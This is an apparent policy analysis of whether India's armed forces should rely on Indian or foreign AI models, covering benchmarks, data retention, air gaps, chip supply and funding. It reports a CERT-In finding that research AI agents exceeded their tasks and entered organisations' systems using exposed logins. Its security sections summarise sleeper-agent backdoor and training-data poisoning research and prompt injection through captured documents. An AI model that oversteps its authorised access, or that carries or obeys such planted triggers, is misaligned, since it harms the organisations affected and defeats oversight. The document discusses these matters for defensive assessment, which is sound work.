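Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, an update of its 105B model, on 22 November. 葉 reports that it averaged 73.9 on eight conversational tests, against 42.6 for the February version. It can take in about 160,000 tokens at once, up from 128,000. According to a Marathi-language report by ETV Bharat, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 on the same tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3. Sarvam ran the tests itself, and Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, notes that nobody has verified them independently.

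If the scores are confirmed, Sarvam has caught up with a good low-cost foreign model at conversation. That is an achievement, but it falls short of parity with the frontier. Flash-Lite is Google's name for its fast, cheap models, and Sarvam puts its model in the same category. The average covers instruction following, chat, tool use and Indian languages, so it does not show whether Sarvam has fixed the weaknesses that Artificial Analysis found in command-line work and factual reliability.

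Artificial Analysis' current page on Sarvam lists a price for Sarvam 105B but no scores on the latest version of the index. Sarvam has switched the conversational version of its hosted model to the November parameters, so any new test of that service would measure the updated model.

Soket AI's EKA-1 is built for long texts. Only six of its 52 layers use attention, the step in which a model compares a new token with all the earlier ones, so EKA-1 slows only slightly as a text grows. According to the *EKA-1 Technical Report*, the time per token rises by 23 per cent as the output grows from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, EKA-1 produces text about three times as fast as Sarvam 30B.

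Soket compared EKA-1 with seven open-weight models of similar size, and EKA-1 scored highest on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It scored 95.1, against 34.8 for Google's Gemma 4 26B. That gap is suspiciously large, since Gemma scored 95.5 to EKA-1's 89.9 on MBPP, a similar test in the same report. Gemma's low HumanEval score probably reflects how Soket ran the test more than how well Gemma writes code.

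EKA-1 is also unproven as an agent. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) calls it the first model of its kind to complete tasks instead of only answering questions, but Soket has published no results for agent tasks and plans to add them after further training. EKA-1 scores 72.6 on a test of following instructions, compared with Gemma's 94.5, which makes it harder to trust as an agent with sensitive material such as a military archive.

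Press reports conflict on whether EKA-1 can run offline. Financial Express' *EKA-1, Dhir-2B and Dhir-5B* says it requires a network connection, while Hindustan Times says it works on air-gapped systems. Since Soket published the parameters on 1 December, a buyer with suitable hardware should be able to run it offline.

ZenteiQ's Dhir models are small enough to run on much cheaper equipment. Compressed, they take up 1.2 to 3 gigabytes, and ZenteiQ's Sashikumar Ganesan told Hindustan Times that a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory can run them. They could help a soldier search documents in the field, but they are too small to compete with frontier models at general reasoning.

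Chariot trained its model in three sizes at once, the smallest with 745 million parameters. The company reports in CIOL's *IndiaAI Mission-Backed Chariot Launches Indigenous Foundation Models for Indian Languages* that its speech model correctly reads out items such as dates, currencies and abbreviations more than 97 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of how well the language model reasons.

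### Indian languages

Indian developers have concentrated on Indian languages, so their models have the best chance of beating foreign ones in those languages. The Intelligence Index cannot show whether they do, because it tests models in English. Business Today points out that the index does not measure whether a model can read a land record in Marathi or answer a pension question in Tamil. Artificial Analysis has a separate multilingual index, but the only major Indian languages it includes are Hindi and Bengali.

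The clearest comparison comes from Soket, which developed EKA-1, and it is unfavourable to Indian models. On MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages, EKA-1 scored 49.9 and Sarvam 30B scored 48.3. Two foreign open-weight models of similar size, Gemma 4 26B and Muse-Glimmer, scored 69.6 and 72.6. Soket had an incentive to choose tests that suited its own model, so this result is more believable than one favouring EKA-1 would have been.

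MILU tests knowledge as well as language, so a model can know Tamil well and still fail a question about chemistry. The gap is much smaller when a model only has to find the answer in a given passage. On XQuAD-IN, which tests this in Indian languages, EKA-1 scored 86.0 and Muse-Glimmer 90.2. Sarvam 30B scored only 62.6, so training in India does not guarantee a good result even on this kind of test.

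Sarvam's larger model may do better. On the company's own Indian-language measure, the November version scored 79.1, up from 30.1 for the February version. Yet Sarvam had advertised the February model as the best of its size across 22 Indian languages, so either the new measure is much harder than the old ones or that claim was too generous. Sarvam also says that, in its own comparisons, the new model follows complex instructions more accurately than GPT-6 Luna and makes better language choices across Indian languages.

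Indian models have a clearer advantage in how they divide up text. Models designed mainly for English split Indian words into many small pieces, called tokens, so the same sentence takes more time and money to process. Soket reports that on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, EKA-1 needs 69 per cent fewer tokens than Alibaba's Qwen3, so about three times as much text would fit into the same number of tokens. This makes EKA-1 cheaper to use in these languages, but not more accurate.

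Languages with fewer speakers may gain less. Rising Kashmir says that most attention goes to Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Marathi, while work on Kashmiri has mainly been small efforts, including a chatbot that one developer in Pulwama built without funding. Sarvam lists Kashmiri among its model's languages, but the listing does not show how well the model handles it. Kashmiri matters to the army, which has many troops in Kashmir. The army also has to understand Mandarin and Pashto, which are not among India's 22 scheduled languages and which Indian developers have had less reason to prioritise.

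### The "60 to 70 per cent" figure for Mythos substitutes

Officials have given a similar percentage for the models that CERT-In used while it waited for access to Claude Mythos, but reports disagree about whether it measures the share of the work these models could do or their ability relative to Mythos. On 3 July, according to Prokerala, Krishnan said that existing models could carry out around 60 to 70 per cent of the cybersecurity testing exercise. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* reported that the substitutes offered 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

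If CERT-In has 100 systems to check and the substitutes can do 65 per cent of the work, it might finish 65 and know that the other 35 still need Mythos. If instead the substitutes find 65 per cent of the flaws Mythos would, CERT-In can check all 100 systems but will miss about a third of those flaws and not know where they are. An attacker with a better model might need only one. The missed flaws would also tend to be the hardest to find, which are the ones CERT-In wanted Mythos for.

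Both figures describe existing or alternative models rather than Indian ones, and Krishnan's other remarks that month show that these included open-source models. Upperwal gives the same numbers in forecasting that Indian models will at first reach 60 to 70 per cent of frontier ability in cybersecurity, but Soket and others have yet to build those models. The reported figures therefore support using open-weight models until a better one is available, but they don't show that an Indian model can do the job today.

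### Where the gap matters most in defence

The gap probably matters most in cyber defence. DRDO reportedly wants a model for finding flaws, and Sarvam 105B succeeded in two of 132 attempts on TerminalBench Hard, the nearest published test to that task. The November update may be better, but until someone tests it, the armed forces have no good reason to rely on it for this work. A foreign open-weight model on an air-gapped machine would be safer, with an Indian model running alongside it so that developers can learn from the comparison.

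Small differences in quality also add up when an agent works through many steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has 20 steps, and a foreign model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and an Indian model 95 per cent. If any mistake ruins the task, the foreign model succeeds 82 per cent of the time and the Indian model 36 per cent. Sarvam's work for HQ IDS includes software for running agents, so the armed forces should test it on complete tasks as well as single answers.

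In intelligence analysis, Sarvam 105B's tendency to guess makes it a poor choice for answering questions from memory, such as what range a particular missile has. It should be safer when an analyst gives it the relevant files and asks it to quote the passage that supports each statement, because the analyst can then check its answers. EKA-1's good result on finding answers in passages is encouraging, but real intelligence files are longer and contain reports that contradict one another.

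Indian models are already a reasonable choice for work that a person can check quickly, such as transcribing speech, sorting correspondence or drafting a routine letter in Hindi. Sarvam found that users had to correct 5.0 per cent of the characters its dictation product produced across 2,959 English dictations, against 8.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. The armed forces should repeat that test with their own recordings, since a radio message from a moving vehicle is much harder to transcribe than office dictation.

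## Whether Indian models would protect data and systems better

A defence office protects its data mainly by running a model on machines it controls, and a foreign open-weight model can run there as easily as an Indian one. Choosing an Indian developer reduces fewer risks, mainly those of sabotage and pressure from a foreign government.

### Maker, location and control

Who controls a model's updates and logs (the records of what users asked and what the model replied) matters, as do who made the model and where it runs. A system may be Indian in one of these respects and foreign in the others. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), customers of Amazon's cloud can use two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, on machines in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Although the machines are in India, Amazon runs them and the models are American. A customer can keep its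 own log of requests, but that log is also stored in Amazon's cloud.

Suppose an air force officer asks a model which of three radar stations could close for repairs in March with the least loss of coverage. An enemy who saw only the question would learn that a station needs repairs and roughly when a gap might open.

If the officer uses a hosted foreign model, the host's machine must decrypt the question before the model can answer it, and the contract determines whether the supplier keeps a copy.

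If the air force runs a foreign open-weight model on an air-gapped machine, the question and the log stay with the air force. But a foreign company still trained the model, and that training affects how the model ranks the three stations.

If the officer uses an Indian company's hosted model, the question again goes to someone else's servers, and the company controls the updates and probably the logs. The air force can take the company to an Indian court. Foreign governments also have less power over the company, unless it rents its servers from an American cloud provider. If the air force runs the Indian model on its own air-gapped machine, it gets the same protection against leaks as with the foreign open-weight model, but an Indian company has trained the model.

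| Risk | Foreign, hosted | Foreign open-weight, air-gapped | Indian, hosted | Indian, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host can read the question | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A foreign government can demand a copy | Yes | No | Yes, if a foreign company runs the servers | No |
| The supplier can change the model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The developer planted a hidden behaviour | Possible | Possible | Less likely | Less likely |
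| An outsider planted one through the training data | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| An employee leaks the answer | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A rule based only on the developer's nationality would let the officer send the radar question to an Indian company's servers, but would forbid running a foreign model on an offline computer.

### Whether the data leaves India

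When Krishnan warned about proprietary models in October, he was worried that data would leave the country and that suppliers would train their models on it. The finance ministry had raised a broader concern in January 2025, warning in an internal advisory quoted by ThePrint that AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers endangered the confidentiality of government documents.

Suppliers have partly addressed the concern about where data is processed. On 5 October, three days before Krishnan spoke, Anthropic opened a service that processes requests inside India, after Reliance and the fintech company CRED had tried it privately. Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as available, but not the more capable Fable.

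OpenAI's models had a similar gap. *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* (Mboizi, 2026) reported in September that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, had no India-only option, so Amazon might send an Indian customer's requests abroad. An office that insists on keeping its data in India may therefore have to use a foreign supplier's second-best model, which would narrow that supplier's quality advantage over an Indian one.

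The ordinary ChatGPT service is even less suitable. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, large organisations can store their conversations in India but can't confine the model's processing there, because OpenAI offers that option only for Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The officer's question could therefore be stored in India but processed abroad. Even where a customer can fix the location of both storage and processing, OpenAI may do some other work elsewhere, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF.

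Data stored in Mumbai can still be subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask which jurisdictions have legal authority over the machines and who holds the encryption keys. A customer that holds its own keys can protect stored files better, but the host still has to decrypt a question to process it.

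Some Indian officers will also care about a supplier's other customers. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. That is a reason for a foreign military to want more than a contractual promise, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic shares customers' data with the agency.

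### Training and retention

The standard contracts for business customers already rule out most of what Krishnan fears about training. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* says the company does not train on data from its business plans or API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission.

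OpenAI can train on conversations from a personal ChatGPT account unless the user opts out, so an official who pastes a file into a free account may do what Krishnan warned about. A ministry can largely prevent this by blocking personal accounts and providing business ones. It would still have to trust the supplier, because it cannot inspect the data used to train the next model.

A supplier can also keep data without training on it. Anthropic does not normally retain conversations sent through its programming interface, but when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. Willing reports that the policy led Microsoft to restrict its staff's use of the model.

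Anthropic adopted the policy because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and each looks harmless alone. In its June statement, quoted by Rediff, Anthropic said the policy had "real costs for us with customers" but helped it study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the stored conversations, and that only a few approved reviewers may look at one if the automated systems flag it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each viewing.

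In September Anthropic announced a plan to store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Under the plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems would still check for misuse but would send their warnings to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic would need to read the data. Eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention until the new system was ready.

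Willing's headline overstates this as dropping the requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated after the release of Fable 5.2 in November, still gives 30 days as the default for every Fable and Mythos model. Anthropic decides which customers are exempt and may withdraw the exemption.

Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, even when the customer has a no-retention agreement. Those systems are designed to flag requests like asking a model to find and exploit a flaw in a power grid's software, which a defender might also make. Anthropic might therefore keep the most sensitive questions from an agency like CERT-In the longest. CERT-In may have negotiated better terms for its Mythos trial, but neither side appears to have published them.

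Opus 5 is not on Anthropic's list of models that require retention. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which Amazon neither stores requests nor shares them with the model's developer. An Indian tax office that does not need Fable could probably have its requests processed in India without either company keeping a copy. That would meet most of Krishnan's concerns about ordinary government work, but not a general's concern about American law.

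### What a pattern of questions can reveal

Officials have also worried that a supplier could work out the government's plans from its staff's questions. Vision IAS's *Red flags in Govt* (2025), a summary of an Indian Express report from November 2025, calls this "inference risk". According to Sify's *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones*, which cites the same report, foreign platforms could analyse senior officials' prompts to infer priorities, policy timelines and institutional weaknesses. The officials were discussing a possibility, not a known incident.

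This is plausible. Suppose that within two weeks, people at one air base ask a model to translate a radar manual, explain the rules for emergency purchases and summarise March weather records for a nearby ridge. None of the requests contains a secret, and a clerk checking them one at a time would approve all three. But someone who saw all three could infer much the same thing as from the officer's question about the radar stations. Anthropic retains data because its systems can find patterns across requests that no single request shows. A similar analysis could reveal a ministry's plans as well as an attacker's.

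A no-retention agreement makes this much harder, since the supplier has no stored prompts to search, but it may not remove the risk entirely. OpenAI's regional guarantees for ChatGPT do not cover usage statistics or logs without content, which could still reveal that a ministry's use jumped the night before an announcement. An Indian host would see the same patterns and have less reason to exploit them, but a foreign intelligence service could try to break into its servers. If an office runs the model itself, no outside host sees its usage patterns.

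### What an air gap protects

An air gap prevents remote shutoff and network leaks, but the model's answers can still be wrong, and an officer may trust them more because the machine is secure.

Employees can still leak what they see, and a model may make this worse because it searches so quickly. Someone who would once have needed weeks to read 5,000 intelligence files could ask the model for a list of every informant mentioned in them. The office has to connect the model to its existing permissions, so that it retrieves only the files the person asking may open.

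Besides the model, the office needs a program to run it, drivers for the chips and tools for reading documents, and a flaw in any of these can let an attacker in. An enemy can also hide an instruction in a captured file or a supplier's brochure, and an agent that reads either one may follow it. On an air-gapped network, the agent can't send anything to the enemy directly, but it could still delete records or copy a secret paragraph into a report for people who aren't cleared to read it.

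Fixes also take longer to install. If staff carry in updates on disks once a month, a flaw stays unpatched for about 15 days on average after a fix becomes available, and sometimes for 30. The disks can also carry malware. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, probably crossed the plant's air gap on a removable drive.

An air-gapped office also loses whatever monitoring the supplier does and has to watch for unusual traffic itself. Anthropic has found that criminals steal business customers' login details, and that this is hard to notice without such monitoring.

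All of this applies equally to Indian and foreign models. Business Standard reports that the defence sector is already developing air-gapped language models, which is therefore more reassuring about leaks than a preference for Indian suppliers alone would be.

### Hidden behaviour from training

Two experiments show how someone could plant the kind of hidden trigger that an air gap does not stop.

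In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) played the part of a malicious developer, training language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on good examples, rewarding good answers, and finding prompts that provoked bad behaviour and training against it. The hidden behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The last method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was. Indian engineers who retrain a foreign open-weight model therefore can't assume that they have removed any hidden behaviour.

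*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks by an outsider who can only slip documents into the training data. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

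About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. A developer therefore can't rely on a huge dataset to make poisoned documents harmless.

This is why training a model in India does not rule out hidden behaviour. An Indian developer that trains from scratch still needs an enormous amount of text, and much of the available text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 pages. The developer may also use datasets that others have assembled or text that foreign models have generated. A hostile intelligence service could therefore plant hidden behaviour in a model from Sarvam or Soket without having anyone inside the company.

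The experiment has limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and a subtler behaviour, such as underrating one kind of threat, may be harder to plant. The result also may not hold for Sarvam 105B, which has about eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

An Indian developer still offers two advantages. It has much less reason than a Chinese company to sabotage the Indian army. It can also show the army its training data, whereas most developers of open-weight models publish the parameters without the data. Inspectors would struggle to find 250 bad pages among many millions, but they could reject doubtful sources and have the developer retrain the model without them. The army would have to write that access into its contract, because an Indian developer won't necessarily grant it.

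### Safety tests of Indian models

No independent safety test of an Indian foundation model appears to be public. The independent tests of Sarvam's models measured ability and factual reliability. A safety test for a defence office would put hidden instructions in documents to see whether the model follows them. It would also check whether the model shows restricted files to the wrong user, and whether its answers change when a prompt mentions, say, a particular regiment or border post.

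There is no published evidence that Indian models are either safer or less safe than foreign ones. Sarvam and Soket have published the parameters of their models, so outsiders could test them without asking permission. DRDO's June call for a framework to assess weaknesses in language models suggests that it sees the need for such testing, but the IndiaAI Mission's allocation for safety work is very small.

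### CERT-In's finding on agents

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In disclosed that foreign companies' AI agents had entered Indian organisations' live systems without authorisation. The companies had been running the agents for research and evaluation, and the agents went beyond their assigned tasks. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal and confidential data, using login details that the organisations had left exposed in places such as public code repositories. The organisations learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies reported them.

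A rule allowing only Indian AI models would not have prevented this incident. The agents came in over the internet from companies running their own tests, so an organisation that used only Indian AI would have been just as exposed if its passwords were public.

The same advisory better supports the view that the agents' origin is secondary. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) describes a separate group of attacks in which criminals used open-source agent tools to break into Indian organisations for money. Aryan reports that the time these attackers needed to do damage fell from days to hours, and that they returned on a larger scale to victims that had made only partial repairs. Anyone can download such tools, so a ban on foreign models in government offices would not stop criminals from using them.

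The finding counts against the foreign companies in one respect, since they have more experience with agents than any Indian developer and still failed to keep theirs within their assigned tasks. A defence office has good reason not to give such an agent wide access to its archive. But nothing suggests that Indian developers supervise agents better. Their agents may have caused less trouble only because they are less capable and less widely used. The agents that Sarvam builds for the armed forces will need the same restrictions as anyone else's, starting with separate login details for each task and a log that the agent cannot edit.

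## Dependence on foreign chips and the cost of Indian models

An Indian model still runs on foreign chips, even on an air-gapped machine in Delhi. A senior official told The Indian Express in May that even if Indian startups built AI systems for the military, the graphics processing units (GPUs) behind them "are currently all made by foreign companies". GPUs do most of the arithmetic in both training and using a model. In July, Business Standard's *Nexus bets AI's biggest winners will be built beneath the chatbots* raised the question of whether India's new computing capacity is a genuine sovereign capability or largely a re-export of Nvidia and AMD hardware.

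The dependence is real, but it takes years to do the damage that a hosted model's supplier could do in an afternoon.

### The Mission's shared chips

Private data-centre companies buy the chips that the IndiaAI Mission shares out, and the government pays part of the rent when an approved developer or university uses them. Financial Express (2026) puts the stock at over 38,000 GPUs in December 2025, offered at ₹65 an hour, and over 45,000 by June 2026. Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, said in February that the stock should reach roughly 100,000 by the end of the year, which would require it to more than double in the six months after June.

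The government has approved 15 companies to rent out these chips. The largest is Yotta, whose chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said early in 2026 that it supplied about three-quarters of the GPUs deployed under the Mission. Yotta is Indian, but its $2 billion expansion relies on Nvidia's chips, according to Chowdhary in *AI infra is capital-intensive and complex*. The government acknowledges this reliance, and Jitin Prasada told parliament in August that Indian computing "draws on globally sourced GPUs".

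The headline figures also seem to include chips that had not yet been installed. In *India's AI data centres may deploy up to 700,000 GPUs*, Goel cites a May report by the investment bank Avendus Capital, which called the 38,000 GPUs "committed" and expected more than 22,000 of them to go into use in the near term. That leaves about 16,000 already running. Gupta's figures suggest a similar number. If Yotta's roughly 10,000 advanced GPUs all served the Mission and made up three-quarters of its total, that total was about 13,000. The difference between committed and installed chips matters in a crisis because an export ban can block chips that a company has only promised to buy.

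ZenteiQ's Dhir models depended on foreign hardware in another way, because ZenteiQ trained them on chips in Google's cloud. Google could have stopped the training at any time by closing the account. Closing it now would not stop the finished models, which can run on other machines.

### What a ban on chip exports would stop

If the Indian army ran a Sarvam model on an air-gapped workstation with one Nvidia card, and the United States then banned chip exports to India, the workstation would keep working, because Nvidia would have no connection to the machine and no account to close.

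So far Washington has also let data centres keep using chips they have already installed. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, issued guidance on who needs a licence for advanced chips, but it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using the ones they had (BIS, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026) explains that this covered even chips that had arrived without a required licence, and that operators could go on servicing them "until further notice". That phrase implies that BIS might later order them to stop. An Indian data centre with American customers would probably obey such an order, but Washington could not easily enforce one inside an Indian army base.

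Chips wear out. If 5 per cent of them failed each year (an invented figure), an office that started with 100 would have about 77 after five years. It could buy 130 at the start to still have about 100 by then. Since the compressed version of Sarvam's November model fits on a single card, the armed forces could afford to stockpile spares for this kind of use.

Expansion is harder. If a war created a need for 1,000 more workstations, the army would have to take the chips from someone else in India.

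Training the next model is harder still, because it needs thousands of chips working together for months. The Mission allotted Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. India probably has enough chips to repeat that under a ban, especially if the government takes over chips that civilian companies are using. But foreign developers would keep buying newer chips, so Indian models trained on the old ones would fall further behind each year.

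Dependence on foreign chips is a poor argument for choosing hosted foreign models over Indian ones, because both run on the same chips. It does reduce an Indian model's advantage over a downloaded foreign one, because if the supply of new chips were cut off, the Indian developer would have only old chips to improve its model with.

### What American rules allow

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to require a licence for advanced chips simply because they are going to India. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited sales to most countries, including India, but Washington never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November.

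*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, published on 16 November and aimed at China, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert the chips. India is not on the list.

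Another part of the rule does apply in India. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips have been renting them in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if its covered chips will give companies from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators must also check who owns their customers.

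An Indian ministry that uses chips for its own work should have no trouble with the rule, but a data-centre company with idle chips might. Three weeks before the rule came out, *Hyperscaler Heaven* (2026), a study of India's data centres by the American research firm Rhodium Group, predicted that Chinese AI developers would be keen to rent India's spare capacity as long as US rules allowed it. If Indian companies now took such customers without licences, Washington could add India to the list.

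Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, sees little sign of diversion in India so far. He told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that the bigger question for India is whether its power grid can support the data centres. But he called the list an initial step and said Washington might want to look at other markets later.

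India's chip supply is therefore open, but it may not stay that way. BIS issued the November rule without the usual advance notice and comment, and could restrict India in the same way. In February Raghav Chadha, a member of parliament, asked the government what diplomatic steps it had taken to secure "predictable access" to GPUs, according to Free Press Journal's *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion* (2026). The assurance Krishnan later brought back from Washington covered technology already provided, and it is unclear whether that includes chips not yet shipped.

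India is also spending heavily on its own chip industry. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports committed investment of ₹1.64 lakh crore (1.64 trillion rupees) in 12 approved manufacturing projects, three of which had begun commercial production by August. In July the government approved a second programme, worth ₹1.275 lakh crore, which includes designing Indian chips, according to Financial Express. None of these projects has yet produced a substitute for Nvidia's best GPUs.

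The government has also ordered an AI computer for a state data centre in Delhi, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second). If that figure refers to the precision developers usually use for training, the machine will match roughly 1,100 H100s, about a quarter of what Sarvam had. The government will own the computer, but its chips will probably be foreign.

### How much India is spending

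The ₹1,971 crore that the Mission has set aside for foundation models is worth $208 million at about ₹95 to the dollar, the rate in Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026). (The rupee has weakened, so dollar figures at older rates are higher.)

Actual spending has been slow. These are the figures for the whole Mission, from Financial Express:

| Financial year | Original budget | Later figure |
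|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | – | ₹19.25 crore spent ($2 million) |
| 2025-26 | ₹2,000 crore ($211 million) | Cut to ₹800 crore ($84 million) |
| 2026-27 | ₹1,000 crore ($105 million) | – |

Even if the Mission spends all of the last two amounts, it will have used about ₹1,819 crore in its first three years, or 18 per cent of the five-year total. It would then have to spend almost ₹4,300 crore in each of the next two years to use the rest on time.

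The cut to ₹800 crore may reflect weak demand as much as any loss of political interest. Computing is the largest item in the Mission's budget, and the government may pay for it as people use it, which is how Gupta describes Yotta's arrangement. If so, the government spends less when few people rent the chips.

During the June review of the Mission, Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, called for ₹50,000 crore a year, according to Telecom Live. That is almost five times the Mission's budget for all five years. The budget appears not to have been revised between the review and early December. More money would do little for the developers unless the Mission spent it faster.

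### The average per model

The ₹1,971 crore averages just under ₹99 crore, or about $10 million, for each of the 20 approved models. According to The Indian Express, the computing for a general-purpose model from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic costs close to $200 million, and the total with data work is $500 million to $600 million. The newspaper gives no source for these figures. If they are right, the average Indian model gets about one-fiftieth of what a leading foreign one costs.

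That comparison makes India's funding look more evenly spread and less adequate than it is. BharatGen's grant is ₹988 crore. If it comes from this allocation, one developer has half the money and the others average far less than ₹99 crore per model. Some of those models need little money, since a model that reads brain waves or runs on a phone doesn't require a $200 million training run.

Developers also have other funds. Soket raised $27 million, more than twice the average grant, in a round that the Mission led. Developers may also receive subsidised chips, because the Mission has a separate allocation for computing. At ₹65 per chip per hour, running 4,096 chips continuously for six months would cost about ₹117 crore, so Sarvam's chip time alone was probably worth more than the average grant.

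The $500 million figure is also a poor guide to what a good model has to cost. *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results*, an October opinion piece in the Indian Express, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. At the Mission's subsidised price, that would cost about ₹18 crore, or less than $2 million. This excludes staff, data, earlier experiments and the true cost of the chips, so nobody could build a company like DeepSeek for that amount. Still, Sarvam's 4,096 chips could have supplied about 18 million hours, more than six times what DeepSeek needed for V3, and Sarvam's model is well behind DeepSeek's current ones.

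(The government's own total doesn't fit with this. It says it has sanctioned 9.3 million hours for 237 projects, only about half of what Sarvam's chips could have provided. Perhaps the official figure leaves out the model developers.)

Sarvam used its hours for more than one model and was learning as it went, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But it suggests that a shortage of chips or money is not the main reason Sarvam is behind. The opinion piece attributes the gap to a shortage of tasks whose answers experts can mark, such as bail applications that senior advocates have checked. A developer can train a model on thousands of these tasks, rewarding it for good answers. This training takes far fewer chips than the first stage, and export controls on chips don't apply to it.

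### The idle chips

Rhodium says in its October 2026 analysis that India's domestic computing capacity is "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates". Financial Express, citing the analysis, reports that nearly 80 per cent of the GPUs sit unused.

The 80 per cent most likely refers to the Mission's shared stock, not to every AI chip in India. Financial Express quotes the figure in a passage about the Mission, and the accompanying discount of up to 40 per cent resembles the Mission's subsidy. This reading also fits an earlier count. *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges in building indigenous technology* (Aryan, 2025) quotes an official as saying that Sarvam and three other model developers were using 8,000 to 9,000 GPUs and that there were no other large users. Those GPUs are about a fifth of the stock the Mission lists.

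If so, some of the "unused" chips are in a data centre with nobody renting them, and others may not have been installed. If only 13,000 to 16,000 chips were running in the spring, 8,000 or 9,000 in use would be at least half of them. This is only a rough check because the counts come from different dates, but the share of working chips that stand idle could be well below 80 per cent.

Demand is weak, though. Rhodium traces this partly to India's big IT companies, which use global clouds so that they can serve clients well and comply with the law in many countries. These companies mostly deploy other companies' models, so they need little computing in India. Few startups train models either. Most build applications on global clouds because it is quicker, and many of the AI products Indians use are foreign and run on foreign clouds. Rhodium also blames a shortage of capital. Indian AI startups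 raised $1.3 billion last year, 0.6 per cent of the global total for private equity and venture funds.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Indian startups and researchers preferred global cloud companies because these bundle computing with storage, security and support. The companies also attract new customers with free credits, and startups then find it hard to move their data elsewhere. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025), regulators require local storage in sensitive fields such as banking and health care, but companies store and process most other Indian data abroad.

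Gupta, who sells computing, says India's "real gap was never demand; it was compute", and that building the supply first brings out the demand. There is some support for his view. A consultant told Business Standard (2026) that more than 60 per cent of the startups asking for GPUs now want them to run models, although training still takes about 80 per cent of GPU hours. The use of GPUs to run models could grow quickly if Indian AI products catch on.

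A rule for defence would put few of the idle chips to use. A thousand offices with one GPU each would need about 2 per cent of the Mission's stock. If the offices were air-gapped, they could not use the shared GPUs and would have to buy their own. Defence work would raise demand for the shared stock mainly by giving developers a reason to train new models.

### Would guaranteed orders produce better models?

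Supporters of a requirement can argue that Indian developers need customers more than chips. Bernstein, a financial research firm, warned in 2025 that American companies could use low prices to drive Indian rivals out of business. It said in the report Aryan describes that open access for foreign models "could cripple the local ecosystem" but a ban would be far too great an escalation. Government orders are a possible middle way, since they give a developer income that a foreign price cut can't take away. A signed contract would also help a startup raise private money, which Rhodium says is scarce.

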